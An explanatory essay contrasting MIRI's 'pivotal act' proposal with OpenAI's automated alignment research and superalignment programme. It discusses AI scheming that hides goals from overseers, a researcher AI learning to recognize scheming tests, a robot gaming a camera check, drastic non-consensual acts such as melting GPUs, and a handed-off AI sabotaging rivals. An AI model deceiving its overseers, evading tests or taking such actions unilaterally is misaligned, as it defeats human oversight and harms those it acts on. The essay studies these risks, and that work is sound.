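# Automated alignment research and the pivotal act: two answers to what the first aligned AI should do

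## What was the first aligned AI originally meant to do?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have proposed two jobs for the first aligned AI, meaning the first system that reliably does what its builders intend and is powerful enough to change how AI risk turns out. The older proposal is a pivotal act, a single action that decisively improves humanity's chances, such as preventing anyone else from building an unaligned AI. The newer proposal, which OpenAI took up in its 2023 superalignment programme, is automated alignment research, in which the system works out how to align its more powerful successors.

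Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing in their goals line by line, and the training can produce a system that behaves well on the examples and differently elsewhere. In a chatbot, that is usually a nuisance. Both proposals are about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". People might be unable to correct or switch off a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

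Many early researchers on the problem also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or months, for instance because AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months could then be decisive, and people would have little time to notice a mistake.

Testing might not catch the mistake either, because the system might be scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a scheming system as one that has objectives its developers did not intend, hides them from human oversight, and carries out multi-step plans to achieve them. Such a system could cooperate for as long as anyone was watching. Milder forms of this behaviour already occur in ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) examined more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698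 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. Their count includes misbehaviour without concealment, so it overstates the amount of scheming in the strict sense.

### Why one safe system would not be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, summarized the reasoning in a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to choose such a future without hurry. That period cannot begin until the end of the acute risk period, when some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Ending the acute risk period requires some new technology. MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) to arrive before any other technology that could do this,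 so it thought the most likely route was to use an AI that safely automates "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". MIRI considered this the most plausible way things might go well, but allowed for less likely ones. It was not a plan for MIRI to build the system itself.

In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI and could decide among themselves not to push it to dangerous levels. After that, he argued, too many people would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence, so someone would have to act during that period to prevent this.

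If ten developers can each build a catastrophic system, nine careful ones protect nobody from the tenth. A developer who builds a safe AI and sells it as an office assistant doesn't stop the tenth either. According to this argument, the first aligned AI therefore has to change the situation for everyone, including people who never agreed to the change. Yudkowsky added that the act must require an AI, because if people could do it unaided they could do it today, and he knew of no act like that.

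The conclusion is strongest in a fast takeoff, when one system pulls far ahead of the rest and the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover. If abilities instead rise gradually and many groups have comparable systems, defenders might use aligned AI to contain unaligned systems as they appear, and no single act would have to prevent disaster on its own.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory whose entries are now on the forum LessWrong, has included the term "pivotal act" since 2015. The term spread more widely after MIRI published its 2021 debates, according to the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, which quotes the definition: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year figure is meant to exclude effects that fade over time, though nobody can measure effects that far ahead.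 For some years people also called world-ending events "pivotal", but by late 2021 usage had settled on beneficial events.

The definition of "pivotal act" is deliberately narrow. Arbital labels the term "guarded", meaning that people will want to stretch it and should not. Suppose a researcher with an AI safety grant wants to write a manageable paper about self-driving lorries. The researcher might argue that the lorries put drivers out of work, which slows growth, worsens relations between states and so makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link held, the paper would have almost no effect on whether humanity survives.

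To rule out such arguments, the definition requires an act to change what determines the outcome, rather than be one input among many. An AI confined so tightly that it can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems its builders chose beforehand would fail this test. It would advance mathematics, which is of some use to alignment research, but the race to build powerful AI would go on as before. An AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed would pass. Each copy would get about 27 years of working time for every day outside. The copies might still not solve alignment, but they could not exist without the AI, and they would have time to check their work while everyone else has to rush.

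The copies spend all those years on alignment research. So research can be pivotal under the definition, unless it joins a large pool of similar contributions, and the two proposals for the first aligned AI are closer in principle than their names suggest.

A deck of cards also illustrates what counts as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and cards are dealt until an ace comes up or another card stops the game. A joker that permanently keeps the aces from coming up is pivotal, and so is a card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90%. A card that raises the odds of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. The definition sets no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, so people can reasonably disagree about cases in between.

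People disagree most about whether delaying AI counts as a pivotal act. Many use the term for anything that holds AI back by some years or decades, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to that use. Bombing every chip factory on Earth would be an enormous event, but within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found better algorithms that could run on the old chips, and the danger would return. But for somebody who expects catastrophe within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give alignment researchers five to twenty times as long to work, and that person may well think it should count. A comment under the post makes the sensible suggestion that a delay counts if it comes with a further plan for turning the time into a lasting good outcome, so six years would be enough for a plan that needs six years.

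Another commenter would rather drop the term. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence across the whole plant, he argued, and hardly ever with one heroic intervention, so sorting actions into pivotal and negligible points people at the wrong kind of solution. The reply was that AGI destroys the world by default, that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future, and that the lack of historical precedents is weak evidence about a technology without precedent. The two disagree about how much steering toward a good future will happen by itself. If developers find that aligned systems also perform and sell better, ordinary incentives will provide some of that steering, though the critic did not claim that they would provide enough. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes a separate objection, that an institution already does harm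 by being willing to carry out such an act.

### How large an act

The usual example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI). In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky described doing this by building self-replicating nanosystems, which are molecule-scale machines, that work in the open air, and using them only for that purpose. He does not recommend it. The machines would have to cope with messy outdoor conditions, which would take "tons and tons" of alignment work, and he said that he had an easier act in mind. He did not name that act because it too is far outside what is politically acceptable.

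Yudkowsky therefore uses the chip example to indicate roughly how much power an act would need to stop every other developer, and roughly how outrageous it would sound, without defending a plan that anyone might carry out. But other researchers cannot check whether the unnamed act really is easier to align, and the example they are left with is one that he disowns. He also denies that any sufficient act could be weak enough to be safe by default.

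### The task as a design specification

The choice of pivotal act determines how capable the AI must be, what it must know to plan the act, and where it must be reliable because an error would be fatal. MIRI called for a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period, because it considered alignment very hard and thought each added capability would make it harder. Some readers thought this meant doing minimal alignment work, so MIRI added a note explaining that developers should over-engineer the system for safety while also keeping its abilities limited.

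According to the entry on the *minimality principle*, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs coming after it from destroying the world six months later. A plan's danger is judged by the thinking it requires, so a plan with few risky-looking physical steps can be the worse choice if the AI has to think in more dangerous ways to carry it out. Searching for strategies across every possible domain at once is dangerous, for example, because the search could return almost anything. A careful design would confine routine searches to one domain and make wider ones rare and visible, with permission required beforehand and a check by the operators afterwards.

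The general type is a task AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes it as a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Asked to paint one car pink, it paints one car pink and stops. Its opposite is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. The task AGI has several advantages as an engineering target:

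- It can query its users before and during the work.
- Its builders can limit its power to what the task needs, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- They have to convey what counts as doing one task safely, which may be much simpler than conveying everything that people value.

According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the first AI "should probably be a Task AGI", while a project might agree to give its second AI the larger job of acting on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

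A specification can also limit what the system knows. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that may understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but models human minds barely or not at all. An AI that cannot model its operators in detail would struggle to manipulate them. This design only works if the pivotal act is an engineering task that requires no understanding of people.

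Yudkowsky's standard for reliability is that the builders must get certain dangerous things right "on the very first try", because one mistake at that level kills everyone. MIRI wanted developers to be able to explain what problem each part of the system is working on and why the parts are safe together, much as a security engineer would explain a piece of software. In 2017, it did not believe that any existing project met its conditions.

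Some objections to the whole approach come from its own proponents. Arbital concedes that a task AGI's users face temptation for as long as they have it, because it does what they order. In the discussion below the entry, one critic doubted that the restriction adds enough safety to justify its drawbacks. If humans must make every medium- and long-term decision, the critic argued, the work soon becomes impractical, and a system that predicts their instructions would do nearly as well. Yudkowsky answered that making a cautious AI carry out a small order is probably a lot easier than making one predict people correctly in every case that matters, but neither persuaded the other. More recently, *Aligned to whom?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, has taken a much bleaker public line. It calls superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a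 lamp", and puts the question of whether to rush ahead at all before the question of what to use it for.

In 2021, Ngo proposed that the pivotal act be to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky replied that engineering nanosystems is lethally dangerous, but that building an AI to solve alignment is worse, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. He said that anyone able to build such an AI safely should first use a lower level of alignment technology for some other pivotal act. Ngo said that this seemed to be a crux for him.

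## How did alignment research become the first system's job?

Within two years of that exchange, one of the leading AI companies had adopted Ngo's suggestion as its official plan. Ngo had argued for it in 2021 because he expected AI systems to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. For a time, people would have excellent artificial researchers that could not take over. His evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It could manage a range of reasoning tasks, but it lost coherence over longer stretches and showed little sign of pursuing goals.

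Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was a poor guide to future AI. He said it had memorized many shallow patterns, and he suspected that AGI would look more like MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays games by searching through possible moves and can search further with more computing power. Anyone who got hold of an AGI like that could give it more computing power until it became lethal. He expected the stage of roughly human-level AGI to last less than five years. He granted that a system that only proved theorems might be a lot easier to build safely, and said he would switch to that research at once if a machine-checked proof could save the world. But he saw very little overlap between proving theorems and solving alignment.

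That month, other researchers pressed similar ideas in a group chat where everyone except Yudkowsky could stay anonymous. One suggested using AI only on well-specified problems, where human reviewers understand why each action is good before they approve it. Yudkowsky answered that nothing so limited was powerful enough to save the world. Another proposed scalable oversight, which gives the reviewers AI help so they can check harder work. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen no plausible account of how thoughts that people can check add up to trustworthy results that they can't check. OpenAI later built its plan around scalable oversight.

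The value of a merely human-level AI researcher also depends on how long it stays the best system available. In another conversation, held on 14 September and published by MIRI (2021), Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI would change the economy, and presumably research, before the most dangerous systems arrived.

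### A minimum viable product

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, turned the idea into a strategy. *A minimal viable product for alignment*, published in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2022, proposed an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. The title refers to the start-up term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is worth having. Leike argued that humanity can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment might not be among them, but that an AI research assistant might still be within reach.

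The assistant would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. He also favoured automation because the field had more projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let an organisation turn money and computing power directly into research.

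Leike's plan required less alignment than earlier plans. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to share everything it knew as long as it sometimes offered something helpful. If people could recognize a good alignment proposal, existing training methods might be enough to build the system. If they could not, he pointed out, they would have the same trouble with proposals from humans. He admitted that a very similar system might speed up AI in general more than alignment, though he expected others to automate machine learning research anyway.

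A commenter on the Alignment Forum agreed that getting alignment research out of weak AI was extremely important, and said that it accounted for much of their optimism. But delegation could fail in many ways, so the commenter thought it was about equally important for people to do the research themselves in advance. Doing so would also help them learn how to automate it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, has since defined "alignment MVP" more strictly, as AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

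### OpenAI adopts the plan

In August 2022 the idea became part of OpenAI's strategy. *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described three kinds of work. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. OpenAI had used it to make InstructGPT follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times its size that lacked this training, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

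This method assumes that people can judge the model's work. When they can't, the model may learn to tell them what they want to hear. The second kind of research was therefore training AI to help people evaluate. In one experiment, a model wrote critiques of its own summaries, and people who read the critiques found 50% more flaws on average.

The third was to train AI to do alignment research, since nobody knew of a solution that would keep working however capable AI became. OpenAI aimed to build an aligned system that would make "faster and better alignment research progress" than people could. Ngo had proposed his pivotal act in almost the same words, but OpenAI did not use that term. It expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing what AI systems produced, and eventually to leave nearly all the intellectual labour to the systems.

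By this time OpenAI had also chosen language models for the job. They came "preloaded" with knowledge about human values from their training text, and they were not independent agents with goals of their own. Much alignment research consists of writing and coding, which language models could do without unrestricted internet access. OpenAI conceded that its models were not yet capable enough.

OpenAI included a version of Yudkowsky's objection in its list of limitations. The least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without good alignment, in which case OpenAI would not get much help from them. OpenAI did not estimate how likely this was.

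### The superalignment programme

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team and a budget for the plan. The team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that human feedback would not be enough to align it, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

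The first goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. Aligning this first researcher was itself a task for the human team, in three strands:

- The team needed a training method that still works on tasks too hard for people to judge. It would use AI to help evaluate other AI, and would study how a model carries over what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise.
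- It had to validate the resulting model. Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and also for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
- It would test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and checking whether its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI would count a solution as a success only if it came with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. If it could not reach very high confidence in a solution, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help people plan.

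### What the researcher would do all day

Leike described the job in more detail in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP recorded soon after the announcement. OpenAI would hand tasks over to AI one type at a time, and its staff would concentrate on whatever remained. Some tasks were ordinary engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. Leike expected the wider field to automate these. His team's job was to automate the rest, which included deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight and what to do next after finishing a paper. Experts often disagree about such questions, and he said the field was "still trying to figure out the basics".

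He wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time, the same staff can do 1/(1 − *p*) times as much. Automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 10, 99% by 100 and 99.9% by 1,000. Time people spend checking the results counts as work that isn't automated, so it limits the gain.

Leike did not think the system needed long-term goals. A researcher could show it a new paper and ask for further experiments, and it would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Software could then combine many of these small tasks. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without the whole project in mind. Leike answered that the model's instructions could include the wider aim, and that people could reward a suggestion for looking better than their own ideas,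 without waiting years to see how the project turned out. This training gives the model less reason to plan far ahead, but it rewards what looks promising to raters, which is a weaker test than whether the research succeeds.

Training in small pieces might make the system less capable. Leike accepted this drawback because a system that does research in-house doesn't have to compete with other companies' chatbots.

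The first system would start by working out how to align its next version. That version would do the same for its successor, until some later system could do very different research, perhaps with mathematical guarantees, and align superintelligence. Leike wanted people to stay in control even after they could no longer follow the details. His plan therefore did not include a full hand-off, where humans no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is sound or safe.

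### The end of the team

The group published its first research paper on 14 December 2023, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20% of the company's computing power.

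The dispute was hard to settle because the original pledge was loosely worded. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not increase as the company grew. It planned to use this over four years on a problem it expected many teams to work on, but SiliconANGLE described the whole amount as available to the superalignment team. A small share in the first year would not in itself have broken the pledge as worded, but it would have been far less than most readers of the announcement expected.

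### Who has the goal now

Leike joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later in May 2024. He now leads its Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's early 2026 report *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, and his goal has hardly changed. He wants a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than people. But he said in January 2026 that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode", because its models were not really superhuman yet.

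Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, argues that automated alignment research will be crucial to preventing disaster as AI becomes more capable. The company has begun running experiments to test the plan. Transformer reports that AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to leave safety work to AI once AI systems can improve themselves, because human researchers would fall too far behind. Leike's main reasons in 2022 were the difficulty of the problem and the shortage of researchers, but speed has since become at least as important to the argument.

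The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, is interested in the plan but more critical of it. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked with Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton to divide the automation of alignment research into four levels. At the lowest level, people write the algorithms and AI partly automates a range of tasks. The publication Transformer places current uses at this level, including Anthropic's agents that design tests for new models and investigate their behaviour. If that is right, years of work on the plan have produced useful assistants but nothing close to the researcher that OpenAI described in 2023. Meanwhile, MIRI has turned to campaigning for international agreements.

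### Which assumptions changed

OpenAI assumed more gradual progress than MIRI had. In 2022 it expected a "somewhat continuous" path from then-current models to AGI, and warned that a sharp break would make most of its lessons from InstructGPT less useful. Leike told Filan in an interview that a system good enough for alignment research could probably also help to build a more capable one, but that a large training run takes months, during which people could use the existing system. He did not rule out a fast takeoff, and recommended automated researchers as a way to keep up with one, since they might do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

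Yudkowsky and OpenAI differed more about whether safety work on one generation of AI would still hold for the next than about how long the human-level stage would last. Yudkowsky gave that stage less than five years, and OpenAI planned to finish in four. Yudkowsky expected training that made a weak system behave well to fail once the system became much more intelligent. Leike hoped to keep each step small enough for one generation to align the next.

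MIRI had also written its specifications for an AI whose design nobody knew, while OpenAI was planning around language models that it already sold and could test its methods on immediately. In 2022 OpenAI could also say that a language model was not an independent agent, but this reassurance has weakened. Transformer notes that the newest models can operate computers on their own, which developers trained them to do because customers want it.

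Finally, a pivotal act needs only one system to succeed once, but Leike imagined the equivalent of millions of researchers working on small tasks, followed by better versions of themselves. This resembles the fifty scanned researchers in Arbital's example, except that the workers are AI systems whose motives people would first have to verify. OpenAI also planned to share its results and help make other companies' models safe, whereas a pivotal act is meant to stop other developers from building dangerous AI at all. The automated researcher would have had no way to restrain a company that ignored its findings. On that problem, OpenAI said only that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance.

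## What does each task demand of the system?

The table below lists the main differences in what an AI would need to know, and how it would work, if it were designing molecular machines or doing alignment research. The entries for the pivotal act are based on the kind of system MIRI preferred, a task AGI that knows a great deal about engineering and little about people. The entries for alignment research are based on a programme like OpenAI's, in which each AI system helps to align a more capable successor.

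| Demand | Pivotal act by an engineering AI | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Physics, chemistry and manufacturing; as little as possible about minds | AI training, human and machine minds, deception, computer security |
| Breadth | One field, in great depth | Many fields, and a sense of how findings from them fit together |
| Length of task | One project | Hours or days for one experiment; the equivalent of decades for a whole programme |
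| How often it acts | Once, after long preparation | Up to millions of small tasks, and again for each new system |
| Cost of one error | Possibly everyone's death | Usually small; catastrophic if it leads people to trust a misaligned successor |
| When the task is finished | When nobody else can build a catastrophic AI | No fixed end |
| Role left to humans | Choosing the act, approving the plan, stopping it if necessary | Setting goals and checking results; after a hand-off, no meaningful part |

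The two jobs differ less in how much harm errors do than the table suggests. Most research mistakes do little harm, because a later experiment reveals them. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment researchers can't count on catching mistakes this way when they make an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. If the assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Yudkowsky said that a pivotal act must go right on the first try, and the same is true of this assessment for every new generation of AI.

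### What a bounded task still requires

A task with a clear end can still be very hard to specify. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers what it would take to build an AI that could safely paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI first has to learn what the goal is. If its builders hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tell it "do this", it might try to get more pink pixels into the camera, or to make people show it more pictures.

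The AI also has to paint the cars and do nothing else. It must not paint everything pink to cover anything that might count as a car, or build a second AI that keeps acting after the job is done. It should ask its users before it develops new technology or takes more resources. It needs an abort button that stops everything it has set in motion, including any nanomachines it has released, which would keep running if only the AI were switched off.

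Much simpler machines already get goals wrong. In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano recalled hearing from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that had to put a block in a slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside.

Christiano thought an AI could learn nearly all of Yudkowsky's requirements from people's judgements. For example, people would reject a plan with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky did not expect this to be easy and wanted researchers to solve the problems themselves. Christiano's approach depends on people being able to judge the AI's plans, and plans for painting cars are much easier to judge than plans for nanosystems or research.

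Limiting how much an AI does also doesn't limit the abilities it needs. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much influence over the world an AI scientist would need, Yudkowsky said the amount mattered less than the abilities required to have any. He pointed out that to someone in the sixteenth century, a request for one mRNA vaccine would be little different from a request for millions. Similarly, an AI may perform a pivotal act only once, but it still needs every ability the act requires.

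### Does the AI have to understand minds?

Yudkowsky named AI code and human psychology to Ngo as dangerous subjects that alignment research requires. He has also listed game theory, computer security and detailed scenarios of AI failure. An automated researcher must also understand deception, because it studies minds that may deceive the people who made them, and it must anticipate what its own successors might do.

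In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that the first alignment method to work in practice would probably be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need. The other 2% would be letting it think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone. Engineering nanosystems might fit this description, since an AI can understand molecules without understanding the people who want the nanosystems built.

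Arbital links several dangers to an AI that models minds in detail:

- It could deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- It could use what it knows about AI minds to improve itself.
- It might model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.
- A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, whom the AI could harm. Arbital calls this "mindcrime".

An AI that knows only about materials would have more trouble with all of these. But Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* says the restriction would also rule out several obvious ways to make progress on alignment, including ways to help the AI understand what its users want. The design is therefore almost useless for alignment research.

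The restriction would also be hard to enforce. The AI would have to recognize whenever it was about to model a human, even while modelling something that people had only partly affected, which could include almost any object in a city. In one version, human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. If the AI requested a new subject every second, the monitors would have to review more than 86,000 requests a day.

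A commenter on the entry doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety unless one well-coordinated group ran the world. The commenter also doubted that the restriction would help much, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people is deeply flawed, and the flaw will probably show up in some other way.

Ngo had hoped that alignment research would resemble other scientific work, and that scientific work would be a moderate step up from proving theorems. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is harder to make safe than mathematics. People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. And on many interpretations of science, it has to design experiments, which means searching for actions whose consequences would show which hypothesis is right. He thought an AI that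 only analysed data from experiments it had no part in would be less dangerous, but he knew of no pivotal act for which such an AI would be enough.

He also doubted that builders could give an AI one ability without closely related ones. An AI that learns to drive red cars, he said, will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, whether or not its builders want that. The same might apply to research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an automated researcher that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model being tested recognize the test. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to work out which clues the other model would notice, and that knowledge would also help it recognize tests of itself. If its goals were wrong, this would remove an obstacle to deception, though the knowledge alone wouldn't make it deceptive.

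Carlsmith concedes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment research involves a wider and more dangerous range of topics than narrow scientific work, and he counts this in favour of plans that use AI only for narrow science. But today's leading AI systems are trained on huge amounts of internet text, which already covers psychology, game theory, computer security and alignment itself. To build a system without knowledge of these subjects, developers would have to give up the standard way of training it.

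Carlsmith also sees drawbacks in the alternatives. If AI does only narrow science, for instance to make people more intelligent, humans still have to do the alignment research, and they are slow, so developers would usually have to hold back more powerful AI for a long time. He concludes that the additional risk of using AI for alignment research seems worth taking.

His point about training data is a strong objection to any plan to turn an existing language model into a behaviorist genie, but a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's other concern, about what happens when a very capable system thinks hard about these subjects. Carlsmith accepts that alignment research would make AI engage with them much more. AI agents already do some of this work, since Anthropic has assigned them to study ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception.

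Yudkowsky doesn't consider narrow science safe either. He has suggested using AI to find proteins that would make adults more intelligent, a task for which the AI would need to understand biology but not alignment. He added that a very smart system that understands biology is unsafe, and that people who tried this would probably die. So he and Carlsmith agree that narrow science is less dangerous than alignment research, but disagree about how dangerous alignment research would be and whether the reduction in danger is worth the delay.

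### An act ends, but research continues

Operators can switch the AI off once a pivotal act has succeeded, but a research programme has no such stopping point, because each success produces a more capable system that somebody then has to align. In the chain of systems that Bowkis and colleagues describe, developers need a good overall safety assessment before they deploy each new one. Because the new system will help to assess its own successor, developers must check whether it is scheming and also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to make the next assessment sound.

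Small risks can add up along the chain. Suppose each assessment has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent. The chance that ten in a row are right is then about 90%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to about 60%. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because successive generations would share training methods and assumptions, but the example shows why the reliability of a single assessment is a poor guide to the reliability of the whole programme.

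The risk could also shrink from one generation to the next. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, suggests in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that if the first systems are aligned and wise enough, they will make their successors more so, and so would not have to be perfect at the start. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this is possible but doesn't know how good the first systems would have to be.

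The AI would also have to stay aligned while it did the equivalent of decades of human work. Over that time it would learn more about its own situation, and ideas that changed its behaviour could spread from one copy to another. Redwood Research guesses that most of the difficulty is in safely matching top experts for any reasonable period, such as a month, and that less of it is in extending that to a decade.

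Nate Soares argues that to do some kinds of research well, a researcher has to keep asking what they are trying to do and why. People who ask such questions sometimes find that they care about something different from what they thought. An AI might do the same, and nobody would have made sure that its new aims were good. This worry applies especially to open-ended work. An AI engineering to a fixed specification has less reason to reconsider its aims, though inventing a new technology may also require a lot of reflection.

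Developers could try to bound the research as well, by limiting how long each AI can work on its own. Ngo imagined an AI that was trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days and would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a week or a month. Yudkowsky thought this precaution was sensible but unreliable. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, had turned out to work on stretches of about 4,000.

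### An alignment MVP is not a hand-off

Carlsmith points out that developers can have an alignment MVP without a hand-off. The AI's research may match that of top experts while its safety still depends partly on human supervision. People might let the research run by itself, read the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem, provided they find it in time.

He also argues that an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do the research, so it would itself be an alignment MVP, and a weaker system might be enough. This gives developers a reason to aim for the research system before the superintelligence. It doesn't show that the research system is easier to align than a narrow engineering AI, so it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's preference for the narrow system.

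Human involvement can decline gradually between an alignment MVP and a hand-off. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people choose the research directions and write the overall safety assessments, while AI runs experiments and looks for bad behaviour. Later, the AI proposes new lines of research and writes more of the assessments. People then act like a funding body, reviewing the results of its grants and deciding what to support next. Redwood Research adds that developers could trust AI with some subjects before others. For instance, if an AI were good at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions.

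But human supervision slows the research. Redwood Research thinks AI systems about as capable as top experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, so a single copy could produce a month's work every day. If people have to understand all of that work, the programme can move only as fast as they do. Reading only a sample would speed it up, but that is already closer to a hand-off. Redwood Research expects human labour to become uncompetitive quickly, and recommends a full hand-off once the AI is good enough for it.

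A full hand-off, as Redwood Research describes it, would give the AI a much larger job than alignment research. The AI would also make strategic decisions and deal with dangers from outside the project, including misaligned AI built by others. It might gain time by coordinating with rivals or sabotaging them. The pivotal act was meant to prevent others from building a dangerous AI, so a research programme that goes as far as a full hand-off may end up giving its AI that job too.

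### Fifty emulated researchers

In Arbital's example of fifty scanned researchers, the AI builds a machine and stops, and copies of the human researchers then run on the machine and do the alignment research. This lets us compare the two tasks when both have the same purpose.

Fifty copies running at 10,000 times human speed do 500,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. Each copy experiences 10,000 years in that time, so the group's longest possible chain of consecutive thought is 10,000 years. Half a million ordinary researchers would do the same amount of work, but none of them could think about a problem for longer than the one year. Long chains of thought are valuable for problems in which each step depends on the one before.

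The copies would have to wait for anything that happened outside at normal speed. A month-long training run would last about 830 years for them, so they would do far better at theory than at large experiments. AI researchers running 30 times faster than people would wait two and a half years for the same run. Matching the copies' total output would take nearly 17,000 of these researchers, and each would get only 30 years of consecutive thought per calendar year.

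To make the copies possible, the engineering AI would have to:

- scan a living or preserved brain finely enough to record whatever determines how its owner thinks, remembers and behaves;
- design computers that can run fifty such brains at 10,000 times their natural speed;
- keep errors in the simulation very small without running a whole human brain as a test, which Arbital's example rules out;
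- do all this without harmful side effects, and stop when the machine is ready.

If the AI were a behaviorist genie, it couldn't judge whether a copy still reasoned like the original. People would have to find out by talking to the copy. At full speed, an hour's conversation would last more than a year for the copy, so people would need to slow the copy down.

In return, Carlsmith says, enhanced human labour might have human-like values by default, whereas an alignment MVP probably requires some success in teaching such values to an AI. That advantage depends on the character of the fifty people and on how accurately they are copied. It may also not last, since no human mind has ever worked for much more than a century and nobody knows what 10,000 years of thought would do to one. Carlsmith also expects most versions of the plan to need a considerable slowdown in AI development while the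 technology is being built.

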